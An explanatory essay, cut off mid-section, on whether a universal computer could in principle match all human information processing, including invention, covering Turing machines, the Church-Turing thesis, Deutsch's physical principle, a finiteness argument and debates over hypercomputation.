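# Can computers in principle do any information processing that people can, including invention?

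## What do computation, universality, invention and "in principle" mean?

The universality argument about what computers could do has two premises. The first is that a general-purpose computer can run any program, and the second is that human thinking is information processing carried out by a physical brain. The conclusion is that some program could do any information processing a person does, including inventing. The mathematics behind the first premise dates from 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described a kind of imaginary calculating machine and proved that one such machine could do the work of all the others. In 1950 he applied the idea to thinking. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists still disagree about whether the conclusion follows, and about how informative it would be if it did. Some of that disagreement arises because several of the words used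 in the argument have both a technical sense and a looser everyday one.

### Turing machines

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of step-by-step calculation. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based it on a person doing sums on squared paper. (The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", is to find a mechanical test for whether a logical formula has a proof.) A tape that never runs out takes the place of the paper. Each square of the tape is blank or holds one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which correspond to the person's memory of where they have got to. A fixed table lists, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to write on the square, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which state to enter next.

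A machine following the table below adds one to a binary number. Binary notation uses only the digits 0 and 1, and 1011 stands for eleven (8 + 2 + 1). The machine starts in the state "seek", on the leftmost digit.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
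| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Given 1011, the machine moves right over the digits in its first four steps without changing them. At the fifth step it reaches a blank, turns back and enters the state "carry", in which it treats the same digits differently. The sixth step changes the last 1 to 0, leaving 1010, and the seventh changes the next 1 to 0, leaving 1000. At the eighth step the machine reads a 0, changes it to 1 and stops, so the tape holds 1100, or twelve. If the machine starts with 111 instead, it carries past the left-hand end of the number and uses the last row of the table, giving 1000.

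These six rows work for a number of any length. None of them refers to numbers, so a person who had never heard of binary could follow them and get the right answer.

Something is computable if some Turing machine can work it out, however long that takes and however much tape it uses. Not everything is computable. In the same paper, Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every possible machine, whether that machine will go on printing digits for ever.

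### Universal machines

The adding machine does one job. Turing next showed how to write a machine's table on a tape. He numbered the states and symbols and spelled out each row in letters. A state is D followed by as many As as its number, a symbol is D followed by as many Cs as its number, and L is a move to the left. Suppose "seek" is state 1, "carry" is state 2, and the symbols blank, 0 and 1 are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The fourth row of the table above (in "carry", on a 1, write 0, move left, stay in "carry") then becomes DAADCCDCLDAA. Putting semicolons between the rows turns the whole table into a line of text, and replacing each character with a digit turns that into a single whole number. The first machine in Turing's paper, which prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, has a 47-digit number.

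Turing then wrote out the table of a universal machine, which works from such a line of text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes its cycle in detail. Part of its tape holds the description of the machine it has to imitate, and another part holds a running record of that machine's tape contents, state and scanned square. The universal machine takes the state and symbol from the latest entry in the record, searches the description for the row that begins with that pair, copies out a new entry with the change that the row prescribes, and repeats the cycle. Given the six rows for adding one and the number 1011 as data, it would have a record ending in 1100 after eight rounds. It can do a different job if given a different description, without any change to its own table.

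An ordinary laptop works this way. Its processor corresponds to the fixed table, and a program in its memory corresponds to the description. It falls short of a universal machine only in having finite memory. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, saw no theoretical difficulty in this, since we can imagine adding storage whenever a calculation needs it. The Manchester computer of his day held about 165,000 binary digits. A laptop with sixteen gigabytes of working memory holds some 800,000 times as many, but some calculations are still too large for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions may need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. Universality therefore concerns what a computer could work out given enough time and memory.

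### The Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote for a living. Thousands of them worked in business, government and research, and Turing set out to model their work. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a human computer can calculate by following a fixed mechanical method. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church arrived at it independently.

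*The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines a method as mechanical if it meets four conditions. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity. School long division meets all four conditions.

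Turing defended the thesis by asking what a person can do at each moment of a calculation. People can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. A reader has to count the digits to see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. People can tell apart only a finite number of symbols, and Turing supposed that only a finite number of states of mind matter, because states that were too similar would be confused with each other. A single step changes at most one symbol, or moves the person's attention a limited distance along the paper. Each of these limits has a counterpart in the machine, so the machine can do the same calculation.

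This analysis is persuasive, but it is not a proof. Nobody can strictly prove that an informal idea, "what a person can calculate mechanically", matches a formal one, and Turing thought any argument for it would ultimately have to appeal to intuition. But the evidence is strong. Church started from quite different definitions, yet they define exactly the same functions as Turing's. So do several later definitions, which are listed in an earlier edition of the encyclopedia's entry on the thesis. No one has produced a mechanical method that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

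The fourth condition matters most for invention, because people usually credit inventors with insight and ingenuity, and the thesis applies only to work that needs neither. The thesis alone gives no reason to think that a machine could do what an inventor does. Claims that no physical process, including those in brains, can compute more than a Turing machine often have similar names, but they are much stronger and need their own support.

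### Information processing

Information processing means turning inputs into outputs through a series of steps. A full description of it gives the mapping, which pairs each input with an output, and the steps in between. Two processes can have the same mapping but different steps. The adding machine gets from 1011 to 1100 by carrying, while a clerk with a printed list of the first thousand numbers and their successors would look up the answer. The theory of computability is about the mapping. It doesn't settle whether a machine must also match a person's steps to count as doing what the person does.

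For a person, the input is everything that has reached the senses up to a given moment, and the output is the next word or the next signal to the muscles. Where chance plays a part, the mapping gives a probability for each possible output instead of a single output. Turing's 1950 paper allows for this by describing computers whose instructions include throwing a die.

The definition leaves out bodily action. Turing made the same separation when he restricted his test of machine thinking to typed questions and answers, because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. When an engineer develops a new valve, choosing which alloy to try and working out why the last one cracked are information processing. Filing the metal is bodily action, although the signals that guide the hand are information processing.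 A program could at most design the valve and direct the work, and would need a person's hands or a robot's arm to do the physical part.

It also leaves out feeling. The engineer may be delighted when the valve holds, but a description of inputs, outputs and steps does not include that delight unless feeling is itself only a kind of processing, which philosophers dispute.

### Four grades of claim

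"A computer could do that" can mean at least four things. A machine in Turing's 1936 paper helps to separate them. It finds every provable formula in a standard system of logic by brute force. Each proof comes down to a series of choices between two options, so it corresponds to a string of 0s and 1s, and hence to a whole number. The machine carries out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on. Suppose a theorem, T, has a proof that nobody has found yet.

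We call a program that proves T *possible in principle* if neither logic nor the laws of physics rule it out, however many resources it would need and whether or not anyone knows how to write it. Turing's machine is enough to show that such a program is possible in principle, because T has a proof and the proof has a number, which the machine will eventually reach.

The program is *feasible* if it could do the job with time, memory, energy and data that people could actually have. Turing's machine does badly by this standard. If the proof of T takes a hundred choices, its number is at least 2 to the power of 100, or roughly 1 followed by thirty zeros. At a billion proofs a second, the machine would need about 40 trillion years to reach it, which is some three thousand times the age of the universe.

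A different program might still be feasible. If T has a proof of ordinary length, one such program certainly exists, because a program could store the proof and print it in a fraction of a second. But nobody can write that program without already having the proof. A program is *findable* if people could obtain it through design, training or search, using methods and effort within their reach. Mathematicians call a proof that something exists an existence result when it gives no practical way to obtain the thing.

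The last grade is *attained*. Someone has built the program and run it, and T has its proof.

A claim of a later grade implies the earlier ones, but an argument for an earlier grade does not establish a later one. Turing distinguished the grades with some care. In a footnote to his 1936 paper, he wrote that he had found a description of the proof-finding machine, so he had a program that works in principle but is hardly usable. In 1950 he wrote that his question concerned "imaginable computers", not the ones then available. He also forecast what programmers would achieve by the end of the century, but presented this as his own belief.

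### Invention

For the universality argument, an invention is something new and valuable that nobody supplied to its maker in advance. It may be a proof, a device, a method or a concept. This is close to how researchers usually define creativity, which is that an idea must be both new and useful, according to *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden also requires surprise. She defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and her examples range from jokes and recipes to scientific theories and steam engines. But surprise depends a good deal on what the onlooker expected, and a valve that solves an old problem is an invention even if it surprises nobody.

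An idea can be "new" to the person who has it or new to everyone. Boden calls the first psychological creativity. Historical creativity is the special case in which, so far as anyone knows, nobody had the idea before. To illustrate psychological creativity, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it was as new to her as it had been to him. Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been steering the conversation and had introduced one or more of the key ideas.

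The same tests apply to programs. The program that prints a stored proof of T has invented nothing, because its programmer supplied the proof. A program that worked out a proof that a mathematician had published in 1850 would have produced something new to its maker, the program, but not new in history. Novelty to the maker is the right standard for judging ability, because whether someone else had the idea earlier doesn't depend on the maker's ability. Historical novelty is still useful as evidence, because if nobody had ever had the idea before, nobody can have given it to the program.

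Many people would refuse to call any computer creative, however good its products. Boden mentions two of their reasons: that the creativity belongs to the programmer, and that a machine has no consciousness or values with which to judge what it makes. Defining invention by its product leaves both objections open to argument, whereas a definition that required consciousness would settle the question in advance.

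### The question in precise form

Turing ended his 1950 discussion of universality by asking whether one particular digital computer, given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, could carry on a typed conversation so well that a questioner could not reliably tell it from a person. A similar question can cover everything people do with information. Suppose one universal computer has as much memory and time as it needs. Is there a program that would make it produce the same outputs as a person from the same inputs, for any information processing that a person can do, including processing that leads to an invention new to its maker?

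## How does the argument from universality run, and what does it assume?

There are three ways to argue that such a program exists. One starts from what people do when they calculate, another from the physics of the brain, and the third from the fact that a human life is finite. They reach similar conclusions from different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

### From the human calculator

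1. A universal machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed mechanical method.
2. Whatever a person does with information, somebody following such a method could in principle calculate the person's output, or the probability of each possible output.
3. Therefore a universal machine with a suitable program could produce the same outputs, with the same probabilities.

Premise 1 combines the Church-Turing thesis with the existence of universal machines. Turing gave it further support in 1936 with an argument that doesn't mention states of mind. In this argument, a clerk does only one step of a calculation at a sitting, then leaves a note explaining how to continue. Whoever returns to the desk can use the note to do the next step and write the next note. The note and the marks on the paper together contain everything needed to continue the calculation. At each step,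 they follow from the previous note and marks by a fixed rule, which a machine can apply.

This works only for jobs that a person could hand over to a stranger by leaving a note of instructions. An engineer who suddenly sees why a valve cracked could not, a minute earlier, have written a note telling a stranger how to finish the thought. Premise 2 has to extend the argument from clerical work to everything else, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

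Premise 2 requires only that someone else could follow a method to work out what the engineer will say, not that the engineer is following one. In 1950 Turing made a similar distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is one that people can know and obey, such as stopping at red lights. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, since a faulty traffic light might show red and green together. But it doesn't follow that there are no laws of behaviour, and he pointed out that no amount of searching would entitle us to conclude that there are none.

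Turing came to this premise some years after his work on computability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, his 1936 analysis dealt only with a mind following a rule. In 1938 he was studying the "intuition" by which mathematicians recognise truths they cannot formally prove, and he did not claim that a machine could reproduce it. By 1945 he seems to have believed that computable operations were enough for everything the brain does mentally, though this did not follow from his 1936 mathematics.

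The 1950 paper explains what a computer needs to imitate something else. Turing considered "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a three-position wheel that clicks round one place every second unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of the positions.

| Position now | Next position, lever free | Next position, lever holding | Lamp |
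|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

A person or a digital computer can use this table to predict the lamp. If the computer is fast enough, an observer who sees only the outputs cannot tell it from the wheel. A digital computer can imitate any discrete-state machine in this way if it has enough storage and speed and a new program for each machine.

Turing did not think that the nervous system was a discrete-state machine, because a small error in measuring a nerve impulse could make a large difference to what happens next. He argued that a computer could still give the right sort of reply. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that does not work in discrete states. A computer could not predict the exact value the analyser would print for pi, but it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking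 3.14 slightly more than half the time. An observer would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. By this standard, a program that imitated an inventor would produce the same kinds of inventions about as often, though not necessarily the same ones.

In a BBC radio talk in 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing reduced the argument to a sentence: if real brains are a sort of machine, then a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain. He told his listeners that they could reasonably challenge several of its assumptions, and he attached these conditions:

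- The brain must be like a calculating machine, which takes in data and gives out results. A computer cannot replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope.
- It must be possible in principle to predict the brain's behaviour by calculation. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do this, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy ruled it out even in theory.
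- The computer must have enough storage. Turing thought that it would probably need to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester machine, unless storage techniques improved.
- The computer must be fast enough. He thought that existing machines might already be.

Eddington's doubt concerns premise 2, but indeterminacy alone does not refute it. The premise requires only probabilities, which a computer with a random element can reproduce. A critic would need to show that even the probabilities cannot be calculated.

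Turing also admitted that nobody had the program. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write. He agreed that this was the best reason for refusing to call computers "electronic brains". He believed somebody would find the program, but said that this was only his opinion.

### From physics

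1. A person's brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
3. The brain's work in thinking is to turn information into information, so a simulation that gives the same outputs has done the same work.
4. Therefore a universal computer with a suitable program could do any information processing that a person does.

The British physicist David Deutsch proposed premise 2 as a principle of physics, now often called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He started from the observation that computing is something physical objects do. A person multiplying on an abacus and a silicon chip running a flight simulator, though very different, obey the same laws of physics (Quanta Magazine, *Quantized Columns*, 2015). In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) argued that even addition is computable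 only because those laws happen to permit objects that add.

His definition of simulation treats the system as a black box. The inputs are the ways an experimenter can set the system up, and the outputs are the results of measuring it. A computer perfectly simulates the system if some program makes the computer's outputs statistically indistinguishable from the system's in every possible experiment with matching inputs. The computer must also work "by finite means", which means that at each step only a finite part of it moves, the movement depends only on the state of a finite part, and a finite rule specifies the movement.

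A Turing machine meets the conditions for finite means, but it can only approximate the systems that classical physics describes. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so there are more possible states than there are finite strings of symbols to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, and argued that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with a finite number of fully distinguishable states).

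It does not follow that a machine would have to be a quantum computer to think. Deutsch found that his quantum computer could compute only those functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can. It can reproduce the exact probabilities of any random process with a finite number of states, while an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers can sometimes only approximate them, though as closely as anyone likes. The quantum computer may be much faster at some tasks, which affects what is feasible but not what is computable.

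Premise 2 is a claim about the world, so it could be false. A device that computes an uncomputable function is logically possible, and Deutsch described how people might test a theory that predicted one. If the device was supposed to report whether any given program would ever finish, an ordinary computer could run all the programs in turn, a little at a time. If one of them finished after the device had reported that it never would, the theory would be wrong. Deutsch showed that quantum theory is compatible with his principle. He left open whether every finite system in nature obeys it, although he thought the little that physicists knew supported it.

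By 2012 Deutsch was more confident, writing in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, "must be possible". His reason was that, given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything physical objects do, in any desired detail. This is a weaker requirement than perfect simulation. But he now described universality as a consequence of the known laws of physics, whereas the 1985 paper had shown only that those laws allow it. He did not think anyone was close to writing an AGI program.

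The essay also answers an objection from the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that people used to compare the mind to steam engines, then telegraph systems, and suggested that the computer is just the latest metaphor. Deutsch replied that universality is a result in physics, not a metaphor. This is a fair defence of premises 1 and 2, but those premises would apply just as well to a kidney or a thunderstorm, and they contain no claim about programs in the mind.

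The first two premises are so general that they are not enough by themselves. They apply equally to thunderstorms and kidneys, yet a simulated thunderstorm does not wet anyone and a simulated kidney does not clean anyone's blood. Premise 3, which corresponds to Turing's condition about bulldozers, is needed to separate thinking from these cases. If a simulated engineer produces a drawing of a valve, a workshop can build from it as well as from any other drawing. People who think that understanding or feeling is part of the work will reject premise 3 even if they accept all the physics.

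The same argument applies even if people think with their bodies, notebooks and surroundings as well as their brains, though the simulation would have to be larger. Deutsch's principle covers every physical object on which anyone could do an experiment, including the engineer's hands and workbench.

### From finiteness

1. In a lifetime of limited length, a person can receive only a finite number of distinguishable sequences of inputs, and can respond to each with only a finite number of distinguishable outputs.
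2. A computer can store any finite table and look up its entries.
3. Therefore some program would give the same outputs as the person for every sequence of inputs that the person could receive.

Turing's wheel shows how this works. Suppose we watch it for three seconds, always starting from position 1, without knowing what is inside. Each second, the lever is either free or holding. There are two possible histories after one second, four after two and eight after three, so a table listing them all has 14 rows. Each row records whether the lamp is on or off after that history. There are 2 to the power of 14, or 16,384, ways to fill in the table, and one of them must be right for the wheel. A computer could run any of the completed tables as a program, so a program that matches the wheel exists, even though we haven't worked out which one.

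In a table for a person, each row would hold everything the person had sensed up to some moment. The entry beside it would be their next word or movement, or a list of possible ones with their probabilities, rounded so finely that nobody could detect the rounding in a lifetime. The table would be finite, though far too large to build.

This argument assumes that people die, that their senses cannot register infinitely fine differences, and that infinitely fine differences in their words and movements do not matter. It uses almost no physics and does not depend on the laws governing the brain. Suppose an engineer had a magical gift for knowing whether any given Turing machine would print for ever. Turing proved that no program could match her on every possible question. But she could hear only a finite number of questions in her life, so a program with a table of the right answers to all of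 them would match her perfectly, even though her gift was uncomputable.

The argument also assumes that there is a fact about what the person would do in situations they never meet, or at least about how probable each response would be, because the table needs entries for those situations too. Someone who believes that free choices have no definite probabilities could reject this assumption. Even then, a table could reproduce everything the person actually did.

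The finiteness argument shows little about thinking, because it would work equally well for magic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Turing had allowed machines with infinitely many rows of instructions, then for any infinite decimal, some machine could have printed it by having a row for each digit. Every infinite decimal would have counted as computable, and the word would have been useless. Computability is interesting because a finite recipe can sometimes deal with infinitely many cases, as a test for prime numbers does. The finiteness argument relies on storing the cases one by one, which is possible only because a life contains a limited number of them. It gives no reason to think that there is a compact recipe for human thought.

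The wheel also shows how much shorter a recipe can be than a table of lever histories. Such a table needs 2,046 rows to cover ten seconds, and doesn't cover the eleventh. Turing's table has three rows and works for as long as the wheel does, because it describes the wheel's internal state instead of listing every possible history. His 1950 argument is also about finite machines, but ones that use internal states in this way.

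### What the program would share with the person

| Argument | Premise that carries most weight | What the program would share with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Human calculator | Someone could calculate any person's output by a mechanical method | The outputs, and also the steps when the person is working by rote |
| Physics | A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system | The outputs, and a model of the physical dynamics in as much detail as anyone chooses |
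| Finiteness | A lifetime contains finitely many distinguishable inputs and outputs | The outputs only, for a lifetime of fixed length |

The first premise of the calculator argument implies that a machine can do rote work by the same steps as a person, but the second implies only that it can produce the same outputs for everything else. For example, a machine built on Turing's 1936 analysis does long division by the same steps as a clerk. But if somebody predicts an engineer's remark from laws of behaviour, the calculation may be nothing like the engineer's reasoning.

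The physics argument can establish more than its black-box definition suggests, because experimenters can choose what counts as an output. If they included the activity of every nerve cell at every millisecond, the simulation would have to match that too. If the engineer's reasoning consists of steps in the brain, a detailed enough simulation would go through corresponding steps. Whether representing the cells by numbers is enough for understanding is a separate dispute.

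### How invention enters the argument

None of the three arguments has a special premise about invention. They apply to everything a person does with information, including designing a valve. Turing applied this reasoning to the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century. Ada Lovelace, who wrote an account of it, had denied that it could originate anything. Turing asked readers to suppose that some discrete-state machine could think for itself. The Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate that machine and would then have the ability Lovelace denied it. Deutsch included invention by definition. In his 2012 essay, he took the ability to create new explanations to be what distinguishes people, so a machine without it would not be an AGI.

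None of the argument's premises requires a handbook that tells engineers how to have a good idea, so critics can't refute the argument by pointing out that there is no such recipe for inventing. To exclude invention, they have to reject a premise, either for inventing in particular or for thought in general.

A critic can answer the calculator argument by denying that any mechanical method would give even the probabilities of an inventor's next idea. A critic can answer the physics argument by saying that something non-physical contributes to invention, or that the brain depends on physical processes that no universal computer can simulate. Either claim, if true, would be a substantial discovery. The finiteness argument would still hold against both, because it does not depend on how the inventor gets the idea.

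Critics of the finiteness argument do better to accept its conclusion but deny that the program has invented anything. A table that matched the engineer would already contain the finished valve design in one of its rows, so it would only output what somebody had supplied, like the program that prints a stored proof. This reply is much weaker against a simulation of the engineer's brain, because the programmers could write it without knowing anything about the valve. They would need to know only the state of the brain before the engineer had the idea and the laws by which that state changes.

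## Is everything the brain does computable?

The calculator argument and the physics argument both depend on the premise that a Turing machine can work out what a brain will do, or at least how probable each response is, to any desired accuracy. This is a claim about physics, and it would be false if thinking depended on some process that no Turing machine can even approximate. Church and Turing did not establish it in the 1930s, though many writers have assumed they did.

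### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves open

The philosopher Jack Copeland has long argued that writers on the mind misread the Church-Turing thesis. He collected examples in an earlier edition of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had proved that his universal machine can compute any function that any computer of any design can compute. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". John Searle thought Church's thesis trivially implied that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain.

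Copeland objects that the thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote with pencil and paper. It does not rule out a machine or an organ with a basic operation that no person working this way could carry out. The Churchlands' claim is false as stated, because no Turing machine can produce certain systematic patterns. The usual example is the halting function. If we number all the Turing machines, the function's value for a given number is 1 if that machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A device that gave the right value for every number would be following a definite pattern that no Turing machine could imitate.

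Copeland separates the original thesis from two others that often go by its name. What he calls the *maximality thesis* is that a person could calculate, by a mechanical method, every function that any machine can generate. The *simulation thesis* is that a Turing machine can simulate any system whose workings we can describe mathematically or as a set of steps. The evidence for the original thesis supports neither. Church's definitions, Turing's and the later ones agree, but all of them were attempts to capture what people can calculate mechanically, so their agreement is not evidence about what other physical processes can do. The computer scientist Allen Newell nevertheless took that agreement to show the limits of all mechanisms.

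Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, disputes Copeland's account of the history. He argues that it departs from the traditional reading, on which the thesis covers every step-by-step procedure, whoever or whatever carries it out. He points out that Turing's 1936 paper calls a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal, and that Turing treated "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" as the same thing in a 1947 lecture. Copeland replies in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Turing had said earlier in that lecture that by a machine process he meant one that his own type of machine could carry out. Müller also calls the maximality thesis a straw man, because it covers every kind of machine, whereas the traditional thesis covers only digital ones.

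The universality argument doesn't depend on who is right about this. Müller accepts that there is good reason to think non-digital mechanisms could compute functions that Turing machines cannot. So even the broader reading applies to a brain only if the brain works by a step-by-step digital procedure, and nobody can simply assume that it does.

The physical Church-Turing thesis, that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot, would cover the brain. Deutsch's 1985 principle is closely related to it, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed something similar that year. Copeland combines their ideas into the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy, and he considers it an open question whether this is true. Researchers often start by assuming such a thesis. For example, Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science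 has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses the physical Church-Turing thesis to connect computer science with physics in order to analyse the idea that our universe is a computer simulation.

The logician Robin Gandy came closest to deriving a thesis of this kind from general physical principles. In 1980 he considered machines whose parts cannot be smaller than a certain size and whose signals cannot travel faster than a certain speed. In one step, only a limited number of nearby parts, of a limited number of types, can affect any given part, so a finite rule can specify what happens to it next. A Turing machine can apply the rule to each part in turn, even if the original machine changes all its parts at once.

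Gandy's reasoning makes the thesis plausible for a large class of machines, but he restricted it to deterministic machines with discrete states. The voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain appear to vary continuously, and some events in it may be random. These are two ways a brain might be able to do something a Turing machine can't.

### Continuous quantities

A continuous quantity has more possible values than there are finite descriptions, so most of its values have digits that no Turing machine can print. If position is continuous, a rolling ball constantly passes through uncomputable positions, but this doesn't imply that the ball can solve problems that a computer cannot.

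To get an answer from an uncomputable quantity, something would have to use its digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes how this might work. Some number between 0 and 1 has the values of the halting function, in order, as its binary digits. If a rod were exactly that fraction of a metre long, anyone who could measure it with unlimited precision could find out whether any given Turing machine stops. But the 33rd binary digit changes the length by only about the width of an atom, so a real rod could store the answers for only about 33 machines, and whoever cut it would already have to know those answers.

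The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann has studied artificial neural networks that use the same idea. The strength of each connection in these networks can be any number, exact to infinitely many digits. If some of the strengths are uncomputable, the network can compute functions that no Turing machine can. Critics reply that nobody could set the strengths with unlimited precision, or know what to set them to without already having the uncomputable answers. A network with finitely many units and numbers of limited precision can do no more than a machine with a finite number of states.

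Even if the connections in a brain naturally had uncomputable strengths, noise would make the later digits of those strengths almost irrelevant. Suppose the voltage of a nerve cell can vary over 100 millivolts, and random molecular motion constantly shifts it by about a tenth of a millivolt. The cell then has about a thousand distinguishable levels, which ten binary digits can record. Changing the fortieth binary digit of a connection's strength would alter the probability that the cell fires by far too little for anyone to notice. A computer that kept forty digits would give practically the same probabilities, and if small errors added up, it could keep more. In some systems tiny differences grow quickly, but the noise grows with them, so the computer again only has to calculate probabilities.

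A 1981 result by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards is harder to dismiss because it starts from a computable state. They showed that a system obeying the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can begin in such a state and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether the starting conditions they used are physically possible. To apply this result to thinking, a critic would have to show that such conditions occur in brains and that their effects are large enough to survive the noise.

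### Randomness

Some physical events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, seem to be truly random. Suppose a counter runs forever, writing 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. We can list all the Turing machines, so we can also list all the endless sequences they print. There are far too many endless sequences to list, and the probability that a random process produces one of the listed ones is zero. The counter will therefore almost certainly write a sequence that no Turing machine could print.

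A physical system that behaves randomly, such as a sample of radioactive atoms, can produce truly random output, which a Turing machine can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physical computation argues that this doesn't amount to computing more than a Turing machine can. Nobody can give the atoms an input, and no rule fixed in advance determines which output would be correct.

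A source of random numbers does not allow a computer to answer questions that it could not answer otherwise. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin ten times and gives the right answer for more than half of the possible sequences of tosses. An ordinary program can find the same answer without a coin, though more slowly, by working through all 1,024 sequences and reporting the most common answer.

The method also works for a biased coin if the bias is a computable number. A coin whose probability of landing heads was the number stored in the rod would be different, because somebody could estimate the digits by tossing it repeatedly. Each extra binary digit requires about four times as many tosses, so twenty digits would take about a trillion. A nerve cell that fired ten times a second for eighty years would fire about 25 billion times. Even if its probability of firing were uncomputable, somebody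 could learn fewer than twenty digits from a lifetime's record, and a computer supplied with the first hundred could imitate the cell without anyone being able to tell.

### Quantum effects

Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of states that ordinary experience treats as alternatives. A computer needs two numbers to describe one particle with two basic states. It needs four numbers for two particles, one for each combination of states, and 1,024 for ten particles. Three hundred particles would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a Turing machine can still calculate, to any desired accuracy, how all these numbers change and how probable each possible measurement result is.

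An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system, although the computation required may grow exponentially with the system's size. If brains used large superpositions, simulating a brain on an ordinary computer might be possible in principle but not feasible.

The physicist Tien Kieu has proposed a quantum method for finding out whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no Turing machine can do for every equation. He would prepare a quantum system whose lowest-energy state represents the answer, then let the system settle into that state. Critics object that he would have to set up and maintain the system with infinite precision. He would also need to know when it had settled, which no Turing machine can work out either.

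At least one problem in quantum theory is uncomputable. In 2015, Toby Cubitt and his colleagues proved that no method can determine, for every quantum material of a certain kind, whether there is a definite gap between its lowest energy level and the next. They designed model materials in which the answer depends on whether a particular Turing machine stops. Cubitt admits that the models are somewhat artificial, and that nobody knows whether the result extends to more natural ones.

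Copeland points out that a computer may be able to simulate a system even if some questions about the system are uncomputable. For example, a computer can imitate a universal Turing machine step by step, but no method can determine, for every input, whether the machine will eventually stop. The universality argument requires only that a computer can simulate what a person does over a limited time, not that it can answer every question about what the person would do if they lived for ever.

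### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Hypercomputation is the computing of functions that no Turing machine can compute. The simplest imaginary hypercomputer is a Turing machine that keeps speeding up. If its first step takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, it will complete infinitely many steps within one second. Such a machine could compute whether any other Turing machine ever stops. It writes 0 on an answer square, then imitates the other machine, and changes the 0 to 1 if the imitated machine stops. After one second, the square holds 1 if the other machine ever stops and 0 if it never does. Copeland uses this example to show that the maximality thesis is false if we count machines that the laws of physics might forbid.

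Müller denies that such a machine could produce a result. Suppose it calculates all the digits of pi within one second and displays only the latest one. If nothing else can change the display, then after that second it should show the last digit of pi, which doesn't exist. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that the machine's steps don't determine what the display shows afterwards, but then we have no reason to treat the display as the machine's output.

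This is a good objection to the pi machine, but it is less convincing against the machine with the answer square, which changes its answer at most once. Müller considers several principles that might permit one machine and forbid the other, and argues that each would forbid both. He concludes that both machines are impossible, but his failure to find a suitable principle does not prove that none exists.

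It is easier to object on physical grounds. The mathematician Brian Davies has described a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which does the same, and so on without end. Newton's laws seem to allow this, but Davies points out that it could not happen in our universe, because matter is made of atoms and obeys quantum mechanics.

The best-known proposal that relies on real physics uses Einstein's general theory of relativity, in which time can pass at different rates for different travellers. Some solutions of Einstein's equations describe a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, in which two paths start from the same place. One goes on for ever by the clock of anyone who follows it. The other takes a finite time and reaches a point from which the whole of the endless path lies in the past.

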